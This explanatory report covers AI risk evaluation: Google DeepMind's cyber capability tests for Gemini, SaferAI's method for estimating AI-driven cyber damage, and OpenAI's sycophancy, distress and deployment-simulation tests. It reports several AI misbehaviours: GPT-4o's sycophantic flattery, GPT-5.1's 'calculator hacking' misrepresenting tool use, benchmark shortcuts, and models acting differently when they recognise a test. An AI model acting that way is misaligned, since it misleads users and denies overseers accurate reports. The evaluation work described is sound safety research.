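The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times. The model could run up to 30 commands in each attempt. It solved 12 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 6 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 16% of its 1,270 attempts. The researchers grouped the challenges by the skill that is the bottleneck.

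| Skill | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Staying hidden (operational security) | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could neither carry out a complete attack nor give significant help with a high-impact one. It made small errors in commands, which added up over long tasks, and it resorted to generic strategies. They thought AI at the time mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale. They also warned that existing tests focused on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected how AI could help attackers avoid detection.

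The overall conclusion is well supported, since the model failed almost everything above the easy level. The percentages for single skills are less reliable, because one success in sixteen would give 6%, and one more success might double that. The results for hard challenges are also inconsistent. The text reports no successes, but the list of solved challenges includes a hard one that the model completed in 10% of attempts.

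The high score for staying hidden also needs qualification. In two of the easy challenges, the researchers told the model exactly how the detection software worked, and it succeeded in 50% and 44% of attempts. When they withheld this information, its success rates fell to 5% and 10%. The researchers also say these challenges needed fewer steps than most, which suited a model that made mistakes in long tasks. A real intruder may lack this information and have to stay hidden for weeks.

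### What the method gains over an existing benchmark

Other evaluations at the time focused mostly on exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill at which Gemini 2.0 Flash did worst, solving 6% of the challenges. If Google had tested only that skill, it would not have seen the model's 40% score for staying hidden. That score may overstate the model's ability, but without it testers would have had no reason to study the skill further.

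Arranging tests in a table of seven attacks by seven stages also lets a developer see which cells have no test, gaps that a single benchmark score would not reveal. Security staff can use the same table to decide where to strengthen their defences. Touzet and colleagues had complained that researchers quantify whatever is easy to measure, but Google DeepMind analysed attacks first and chose its tests from that analysis.

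The researchers had planned to measure how much AI reduces the effort needed for each stage of an attack, for example by comparing how long people take with and without it, but their published results show how often the model solved a challenge alone. These results don't measure uplift, because a model that fails alone may still save an expert days of work.

### How Google revised the tests

Google uses the results to judge whether a model is near a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches this level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google also sets a lower "alert threshold" to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

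Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold in 2025. The 50 challenges, now called the "key skills" benchmark, were then one of several test sets. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists them alongside three older sets of hacking puzzles that range from undergraduate to professional level. By November, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company had retired its other cyber tests because they added little information beyond what the key skills benchmark provided.

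That benchmark was itself becoming too easy. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of its 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but Google's experts counted those as solved because they thought it could probably have succeeded without one.

Differences in testing account for some of the progress since Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of solving the challenge in n attempts is

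1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 10% with ten attempts and 53% with 75. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 10 to 30 attempts per challenge and Gemini 3 Pro had 75. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100, so extra attempts cannot explain Gemini 3 Pro's improvement over it. However, Gemini 3 Pro also had new tools, including web search. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the scores are not strictly comparable and says that it cares more about measuring its newest models accurately. That is the right priority for a release decision, but it makes the scores a poor basis for forecasting.

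Google had expected the benchmark to become inadequate and had already built 13 harder challenges with the same outside partner. Each simulates a complete attack. For example, the model must explore a network, break into one machine and use it to reach another. The new set covers all seven attack chains, which the original did not. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. Based on this preliminary result, Google DeepMind concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but below the critical level.

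The result is consistent with the earlier finding that a model could complete short tasks but not long ones. However, it is weak evidence about uplift, because a model that completes every step but the last scores zero, just like one that fails at the start. A human attacker could use the first model and do the last step themselves. Google DeepMind did not report how far Gemini 3 Pro got in the new challenges, or what score would indicate that a model had reached the critical level.

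The risk model changed less visibly. Google DeepMind still refers to the seven attack chains from March 2025 and does not mention adding or dropping any. But it did study more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. For each attack, one or two experts estimated what every stage had cost and how much of that stage AI could foreseeably automate. The company used these estimates to interpret its test results but did not publish them in the report.

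Within eight months of publishing the method, Google introduced harder tests because its models were improving. There is no public evidence that a new kind of attack led to a new test.

In February 2026 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model again passed the alert threshold but did not reach the critical level, according to its model card, as quoted by the online archive ConductAtlas. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out the current rules. It commits the company to testing the specific scenarios that its threat modelling identifies, which links tests to risk models more clearly than the EU Code does.

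Other rules leave Google more discretion. In November 2025, its practice was to reassess a later version of a model if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Under the 2026 rules, Google reassesses such a version only if it also believes the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. If a model crosses an alert threshold but Google judges that the critical level is still distant and the risk acceptable, Google may move the threshold. This is reasonable when a test has become too easy to be informative. But it also allows Google to respond to a warning by changing what triggers it, so outsiders would need to see the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change to judge it.

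These rules are weaker on monitoring after release. Google DeepMind writes that its risk assessments and safeguards "may be updated" in response to what it finds after release. It also reviews its testing methods at least once a year, but no rule requires it to add a test when it observes a new kind of attack.

### What an analysis of past attacks can miss

A catalogue of attacks includes only those that someone noticed. The Threat Intelligence Group looked at Gemini use by groups it already knew, so the record probably underrepresents unknown groups and those that use other companies' models. The record also reflects what earlier models could do. Most of the examples that Rodriguez and colleagues give show people asking for help with one task at a time, whereas in the espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered later in 2025, an AI agent did much of the work itself.

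AI could also make some attacks practical that no chain describes. A human gang studies a few promising targets because its time is limited. A group with thousands of AI agents might skip this research and try every target at once. Tests of target research would then measure a skill that these attackers no longer need. The researchers expected criminals to adapt and planned to keep updating the chains. Until the chains cover such attacks, they belong in Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other", and open-ended testing is more likely to reveal them than a test based on a known chain.

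The choice of bottlenecks depends heavily on expert judgement. The appendix to the March 2025 text lists 27 bottlenecks for six attacks, including five for malware, but gives no cost figures to show which matter most. The later estimates of cost by stage are an improvement, but with only one or two experts per attack, Google can learn little about how widely experts disagree. If one expert attributes 50% of an attack's cost to building tools and another attributes 20%, a model that halves that work would cut the total cost by 25% on the first estimate and 10% on the second.

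Cost shares are also least informative about inexperienced attackers. If a novice cannot build the tools at all, building them has no meaningful share of the attack's cost, and a model that supplies them makes possible an attack that the novice could not have carried out before. To estimate the resulting harm, Google would also need to know how many novices would try and how often they would succeed. SaferAI's models express quantities like these as probabilities.

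## SaferAI: turning test scores into estimates of cyber damage

Google DeepMind asked how much cheaper AI could make each stage of an attack, and researchers at SaferAI asked how much damage attackers would then do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method for estimating that damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Both papers appeared in December 2025, and all eight people who wrote the first also worked on the second.

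The analysts first choose attack scenarios, build a risk model of each, and estimate how much damage each attack would cause if nobody used AI. They then pick *key risk indicators*, which are measurable signs of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores. Experts estimate how each score would change the numbers in the risk model. Finally, the analysts run a simulation to combine these estimates into a yearly total for the damage in dollars.

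### Four factors multiplied together

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues calculate:

yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × damage per success

Actors are the people or gangs who try this kind of attack, and p₁ to pₙ are their chances of completing each step. The chances multiply because the attack fails if any step fails.

In an invented version of the hospital attack, fifty gangs each make four attempts a year. They get into the network in 50% of attempts, find the backups in 40% of those break-ins, and encrypt everything in 25% of the cases where they find the backups. Each successful attack costs $2 million.

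50 × 4 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25) × $2 million = $20 million

Ten of the 200 attempts succeed. If a new AI model raises the chance of the last step to 0.5, twenty succeed and the yearly damage doubles to $40 million.

Doubling any other factor would have the same effect, so a developer can't tell from the formula alone which test to run next. The choice depends on how uncertain each factor is. Suppose experts think that, with the new model's help, the three chances could lie anywhere in the ranges below. The last column shows the yearly damage as one chance moves across its range and everything else stays at its original value.

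| Step | Plausible chance with AI | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 0.45 to 0.55 | $18 million to $22 million |
| Find the backups | 0.35 to 0.5 | $17.5 million to $25 million |
| Encrypt everything | 0.1 to 0.6 | $8 million to $48 million |

The developer should test the last step, perhaps by having the model try to encrypt a simulated hospital network without setting off alarms. A better test of the first step could move the estimate by only $2 million either way. If nobody knew whether there were 20 gangs or 200, the damage could be anywhere from $8 million to $80 million, and paying someone to go through police records might be the best investment. Murray and colleagues expect better estimates of counts and costs to be the first priority, because counts and costs have no upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1.

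The SaferAI researchers estimate probabilities, whereas Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis estimates attackers' costs. They chose probabilities because the same measure works for other dangers, and because cost mixes time, money and knowledge. They concede that a cost-based model may give a simpler idea of uplift.

### Nine attacks and the damage without AI

A scenario in this method combines an attacker, a target and a way of attacking. Murray and colleagues started from lists that allow 560 combinations. For the cyber paper they kept nine, favouring common, realistic attacks that AI would probably help with.

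| Attacker | Attack |
|---|---|
| An amateur | Redirecting invoice payments through phishing |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Stealing data with bought passwords and demanding money |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Phishing for passwords and selling them to other criminals |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a company's service with traffic |
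| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Ransomware against a small company |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Ransomware against a large company |
| A leading state hacking unit | Sabotaging a regional electricity company |
| A leading state hacking unit | Sabotaging a much larger electricity company |
| A top-priority unit of a leading state | Stealing weapon and aircraft designs |

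The amateur in the first row commits much the same fraud as the criminal with the letter-writing chatbot. The list also has the same weakness as Google DeepMind's, which is that it favours attacks people have already seen. It would not include, for example, an AI agent that attacked self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. Murray and colleagues accept this, but argue that new kinds of attack probably make up a fairly small part of the danger over the next 12 months. Their argument covers only that year, so someone has to redo the list regularly.

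The researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 kinds of action. They generally kept a step only if failing at it would end the attack. They published the fullest details for ransomware against a company with 75 to 250 employees. Without AI, the gang has a 60% chance of getting in through a flaw in a public website, 50% of running its program, 70% of gaining administrator rights, 65% of spreading through the network and 80% of encrypting the data. Four further steps, such as copying files out unnoticed, bring the overall chance down to 6.4%. With ten gangs making 200 attempts each, the baseline is:

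10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

These estimates are less exact than they look. Murray and colleagues had two sources that put the share of victims who pay at about 30% and a survey by the security company Sophos that put it at 56%. They used 30%, partly because Sophos might have asked companies only about their worst attack. Many other inputs are at least as uncertain, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks.

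The researchers compared their result with outside figures. In their baseline, the ten gangs, with about 100 members in total, collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all roughly 3,000 people in this trade earned as much per person, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million. The research company Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The ransom figures are therefore plausible, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage. The rest is what victims spend on recovery, which this comparison does not cover.

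A specialist also reviewed each baseline. To test whether reviewers would notice errors, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified and supported with false reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and unintentional errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

### From a benchmark score to a chance of success

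The researchers considered about two dozen cyber benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

A trial comparing attackers with and without AI would measure uplift more directly than benchmarks do, but such trials are expensive, nobody can run a realistic one with state spies, and the results apply only to existing AI models. With benchmarks, Murray and colleagues can also estimate uplift from future models. They ask experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably solve one particular task and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. The experts then estimate the chance that a gang with full use of this model would succeed at, say, getting into the network.

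Experts answer this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and their answers form a curve. In the hospital example, they might put the chance of encrypting everything at 0.25 if the model can solve only the easiest task, and at 0.5 if it can solve the third. When a developer tests a new model, analysts can read its chance off the curve without asking the experts again.

Real models do not solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. OpenAI's o3 solved five BountyBench tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. To place o3 on the curve, Murray and colleagues added up these ranks to get 113, then added the ranks from 1 upwards, stopping before the total reached 113. The ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, though it had solved only two of them. The experts' estimates therefore describe a hypothetical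 model that may differ considerably from the real one.

Some steps had no suitable benchmark. The researchers used Cybench for ransom negotiations because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well a gang can encrypt data, but they acknowledged that neither benchmark was ideal. The benchmarks also don't test how well a model deceives people, which is central to phishing. Evaluators can use these gaps to decide which tests to build. Until those tests exist, the estimate for such a step depends on the experts' guess about how far coding skill carries over to persuasion.

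Both benchmarks also have a ceiling. Once a model can solve every task, any stronger model gets the same estimate. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks that were far from this point. The best results they used, as of October 2025, were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. But for stronger models they will need harder tasks, as Google DeepMind did, and the experts will have to answer new questions about those tasks. The first set took them weeks or months.

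### How the experts' answers become a total

Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 the team approached, estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small companies. They followed a modified *Delphi procedure*, in which people make estimates alone, discuss their reasons, and then revise their estimates alone. Each expert made 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability.

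The experts gave each answer as a *three-point estimate*, with a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values. They also stated how confident they were that the true value lay between the two limits. For the hospital, an expert might put the chance of encrypting everything at 0.5, with limits of 0.3 and 0.7 and 80% confidence.

The discussion showed why the experts disagreed. Some thought AI would bring new gangs into ransomware. Others replied that the main barrier was not technical, because established groups choose whom they work with, and one, LockBit, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. They also disagreed about whether an AI model excellent at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. A researcher could look for evidence on either point, which would be harder if the experts had only rated the risk as "high".

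Some of the experts' answers did not make sense. Murray and colleagues report that one expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, estimated that a factor's value with AI would be a third of its value without AI, and that another gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of AI ability.

The team combined the answers using a *Monte Carlo simulation*. In each round, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values and records the result. After thousands of rounds, the results show how much the estimate could vary.

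Multiplying the best guesses would be simpler, but it gives the wrong average when a range is lopsided. For counts and costs, the researchers used a distribution with this average:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If a successful attack on a hospital most likely costs $2 million but could cost anything from $1 million to $9 million, the average is $3 million. The ten successful attacks would then cost $30 million a year instead of $20 million.

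Even this range reflects the experts' uncertainty about an average year, not how bad a single year could be. Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying likelihood by damage for a similar reason. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling rare catastrophes separately.

Another objection is that the steps depend on one another. Suppose half of the 50 gangs are skilled and half are clumsy. The skilled gangs have chances of 0.6 and 0.4 at the last two steps, and the clumsy ones have 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.25, so the formula still gives ten successes, but there would be 13 because most of the gangs that find the backups are skilled and do better at the next step.

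Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such links. The SaferAI method deals with this one by asking experts for the chance of each step *given that the previous step succeeded*. An expert who follows this instruction will put the last step at 0.325, and the formula will give 13. This solution is sound if experts can keep the instruction in mind through 50 estimates, but it doesn't cover every link. More criminals may attempt an attack that works more often, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model this effect.

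### What the estimates showed

Because the human procedure is slow, the team used it for only one scenario. For all nine scenarios, they also obtained estimates from five simulated experts, which were copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each instructed to answer as a cybersecurity specialist with a particular background. One human expert checked all the simulated experts' figures for implausible values.

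With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated average yearly damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts thought AI would help with researching victims and writing personal messages. This is plausible, but the two benchmarks fit this kind of attack worst. When the simulated experts assumed an AI model that could solve every benchmark task, the estimates were higher still.

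Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change, using logarithms because the factors multiply. If AI doubled the chance of encrypting a hospital's data and increased the number of gangs by half, the damage would triple. The encryption step would account for ln 2 / ln 3, or 63%, of the rise, and the extra gangs for the other 37%. No factor was the main cause in all nine scenarios, and AI did not consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers.

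In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time could mislead or slow down an attacker, but the fall is poor evidence of this because the researchers found another cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average even if the best guess stays the same. For example, if a hospital attack most likely costs $2 million, a range of $1 million to $3 million gives an average of $2 million, compared with $3 million for the wider range above.

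The simulated experts' answers produced these totals for ransomware attacks on small companies. The figure has a 5% chance of being below the low estimate and a 5% chance of being above the high one.

| AI available to the gangs | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

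The $102 million baseline came from simple multiplication, while the first "most likely" figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. The two are not comparable, so the fact that they are almost the same doesn't mean that AI made no difference.

The nine human experts expected AI to increase the damage by more than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their counts and costs were up to 70% lower, and these differences compound when multiplied. For current AI, part of the gap may arise because the researchers matched the two groups to slightly different benchmark tasks.

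If the human experts are right, the totals for the other eight scenarios are probably too low, a possibility that Murray and colleagues raise. They also suspect that five versions of one AI model agree with each other partly because they are so similar. They defend the experiment on the practical grounds that an AI estimator that only matched human forecasters would still be valuable, because it could produce far more estimates at a much lower cost. The comparison does not yet show that AI and human estimates match for counts and costs, and even perfect agreement would not prove that either group was right.

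### What would show an estimate to be wrong

The most common complaint about estimates like these is that they make guesswork look like measurement. The cyber paper's appendix adds to this impression by printing the totals to fractions of a cent, even though the high estimates are about 100 to 200 times the low ones. Murray and colleagues partly agree. They advise readers not to base decisions on the exact figures, and recommend using the estimates for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first.

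Murray and colleagues' main argument for using numbers anyway is that a number can turn out to be wrong, unlike a rating such as "moderate". They argue that if analysts predict a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures stay flat, the analysts have good reason to review their estimates and the factors behind them.

In the hospital example, the analysts expected 20 successful attacks a year with AI. Suppose hospitals then report nine. If the attacks succeed or fail independently and the true average is 20, there is less than a 1% chance of seeing nine or fewer. The analysts should doubt their estimate and could use Bayes' theorem to revise it. But they could not tell from the count alone whether there were fewer gangs than they thought or the gangs failed more often. They would also need to know what share of successful attacks hospitals report. If hospitals report only half, nine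 reports suggest about 18 attacks, which is close to the forecast.

Real figures also vary for reasons unrelated to AI. In the Sophos surveys that Murray and colleagues cite, the average cost of recovering from ransomware fell from $2.83 million in 2024 to $1.53 million in 2025. A tenfold increase would stand out against changes of this size, but a 30% increase would not. Murray and colleagues expect security companies to notice a substantial increase in ransomware attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench. In the cyber paper, however, the simulated experts' estimate of the most likely number of attempts per gang rises only from about 215 a year with current AI to about 250 with AI at that level, which would be easy to miss.

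Criminals also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal data and encrypt it, but now mostly just steals it. Analysts who adjusted only the percentages in their model, and not its steps, would keep estimating an encryption step that the group now usually skips.

It might also be hard to tell whether a failed forecast reflects a flaw in the risk model, because the estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI model and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Murray and colleagues justify this by pointing out that people still get around the safeguards of leading models and that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets access. Until someone does, anyone defending a forecast that was too high can credit better safeguards or better defences. The wide ranges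 also make the forecasts harder to refute, because a yearly loss of $50 million and one of $2 billion would both be consistent with the estimate for the strongest AI.

The same ranges would make a limit hard to enforce. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and SaferAI hopes that regulators will one day set numerical limits for AI. If the limit for small-company ransomware were $500 million a year, it would fall within the range for the strongest AI, so a regulator would have to decide what chance of exceeding it is acceptable.

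A middle course is to use broad bands. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood and impact. Bands with defined limits suit uncertainty this large better than dollar figures do. But a developer deciding which test to run next needs the separate factors, which can't be seen from a single position on a grid.

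Murray and colleagues consider the check least affected by noise to be publishing predictions before an uplift trial and comparing them with the results. The trial's organisers control who has the AI model and which defences are in place, so changes in either can't explain a wrong prediction. A trial could correct the estimated chance of success at a single step, such as finding a hospital's backups. Estimates of how many gangs there are and how often they attack would still have to come from police and security companies.

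## ChatGPT: turning problems seen in use into tests

OpenAI can observe some harms without waiting for outside reports because they happen in conversations with its own chatbot, ChatGPT. In 2025, the company twice added tests because of problems that appeared in use. It later began turning the conversations into tests.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

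The problem came from training. OpenAI has a model write replies, rates them using several "reward signals", and adjusts the model so that highly rated replies become more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This signal and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

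Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran *offline evaluations*, which test a model on prepared prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while everyone else kept the old one, and those users seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers who talk with each new model to get a feel for it. Some of them said the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not been told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague concerns against the good test results and decided to release the update.

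None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, also discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document has a whole section on the subject. OpenAI's researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but nobody had made that work part of the release process.

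The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied on the same kind of feedback that had helped to cause the problem in training. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two replies people prefer, and by how they use the product. People may enjoy sycophantic replies, at least for a few days, so the flattering model was likely to score well again.

OpenAI reacted quickly once the model was in use. Its staff watched early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April were sure that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, four days after the update's release began, they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Many people may still have used the update, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according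 to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

On 2 May OpenAI announced new release rules. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used tests for false statements and deception mainly to track progress. It now promised to treat behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It was also adding sycophancy tests to the release process. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

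The blocking rule is the most important of these changes because testers' unease had no formal weight under the old process. But OpenAI did not specify how much unease is enough to block a release, so executives who want to go ahead can still decide that a warning is too vague.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether OpenAI still runs the sycophancy tests. OpenAI publishes a report on its safety testing, called a system card, with each major model. Neither the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) nor the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has a section on sycophancy, but the company may be running the tests without publishing the results.

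### Counting users in distress

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Some of these people were in danger. In a later post on users in crisis, OpenAI acknowledged that its filters had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. It also said it was working to make its safeguards reliable in long conversations.

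OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how common such conversations are. To produce the estimates, the company first wrote "taxonomies", detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad replies. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. The guide for emotional reliance, for instance, distinguishes ordinary friendly use from signs that someone is becoming attached to the chatbot at the expense of other people, their obligations or their own well-being.

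| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had that spring, 0.15% would be 750,000 people. We cannot add the rows, because one person may show several of these signs. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

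OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change these numbers considerably, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. For example, suppose that 100 in every million messages show signs of psychosis or mania, matching OpenAI's figure of 0.01%. A detector finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages, or about 1,000. Fewer than one in ten flagged messages would actually show these signs, and counting flags would overestimate the rate about elevenfold.

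The company could subtract the false alarms, but only if it knew their rate very precisely. If it assumed a rate of 0.1% and the true rate was 0.105%, its estimate would be roughly 0.016% instead of 0.01%. OpenAI did not publish its detectors' error rates with the estimates, so the estimates are best read as rough orders of magnitude. They still give a risk model a figure for how often the dangerous situation arises, which it previously lacked.

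To assess how well ChatGPT replied in these situations, OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found that an updated GPT-5, released on 3 October, gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o for mental health, 52% fewer for self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer for emotional reliance.

Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. How far that exceeds chance depends on how many replies they approved. Two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. If each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and 71% would be barely better than chance. OpenAI called the agreement fair but did not publish the approval rates.

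Automated graders then scored more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. They rated the updated GPT-5 as following the guides in 92% of mental health conversations, up from 27% for the August version. The rate rose from 77% to 91% for self-harm and suicide, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. OpenAI also estimated that replies falling short of the guides had become 65% to 80% less common in real traffic. These estimates all show improvement, but OpenAI wrote the guides and used them both to train the model and to grade the result. The clinicians' ratings are a somewhat more independent check.

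### What the distress tests found in 2026

OpenAI already tested its models' replies about suicide and self-harm before release. In October 2025, alongside its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. It reported on all three areas when it released GPT-5.1 the following month. The GPT-5.1 system card also explains that offline scores differ from live measurements because the offline conversations, which are typically very long and contain bad replies from earlier models, are close to a worst case.

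OpenAI was still using the tests in spring 2026, but had made them harder because models had begun to score close to the maximum on the older versions. In the new tests, a simulated user held a long conversation with the model, adapting to its replies and trying to draw out a bad one. The table gives the GPT-5.5 card's figures for the share of replies that broke none of OpenAI's safety policies.

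| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 93.7% |

Most of the improvement came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The share of bad replies about self-harm rose from 2.3% to 6.3% with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI did not explain the rise beside the table. In *GPT 5.5*, the AI blogger thezvi saw no improvement in any of the three areas and pointed out that the scores only measure whether a reply broke the rules, so a reply can score well without helping someone in a crisis.

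With GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model released in May 2026, OpenAI faced a situation similar to that of April 2025. The share of acceptable replies on emotional reliance fell from 99.5% for its predecessor to 96.3%, though the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model on live users. This time, however, its staff checked whether replies were safe as well as whether users liked them, and the company promised to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

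In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported separate tests of emotional reliance and self-harm for users under 18, on which GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also covered conversations that show a user may be planning self-harm or violence only when read as a whole. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and test sets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare scores across system cards. To show whether ChatGPT has become safer over several years, OpenAI therefore needs to run older models on the new tests, as it did in the table above.

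### Replaying real conversations with a new model

The sycophancy and distress tests each target a known problem. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a more general approach, which they called *production evaluations* ("production" means real use by the public). The company now calls it deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account.

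Before releasing GPT-5.4, researchers test it on a large random sample of recent conversations. They cut each one off after a user's message, such as the sixth in a chat with GPT-5.2 about a household budget, and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. Other automated graders, built on GPT-5 Thinking, look for 20 known kinds, from sexual content to false claims about having used a tool. If 20 in 100,000 replies contain sexual content, the researchers predict the same rate after release. Once the model is public, they run the same graders on its real replies and compare the results with their predictions.

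The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four releases. Because the researchers sampled at random, they did not have to guess which situations might cause trouble. In principle, this addresses what went wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and ordinary conversations soon revealed it. But somebody still has to recognise the fault in the replies, and sycophancy as such is not among the study's 20 categories. The closest are emotional reliance and replies that reinforce a user's delusions.

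The audit's one discovery was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues knew of no other significant new form of misbehaviour in ChatGPT over the period. They found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before release, but they checked this in retrospect and only for this one, fairly common fault. When they audited real conversations with GPT-5.4, they found no new kind of misbehaviour.

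### When a model recognises a test

Replaying real conversations also helps with a problem in most other safety tests. AI models can often tell they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would with a real user. OpenAI researchers have written that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests, which look for behaviour that goes against what developers and users want.

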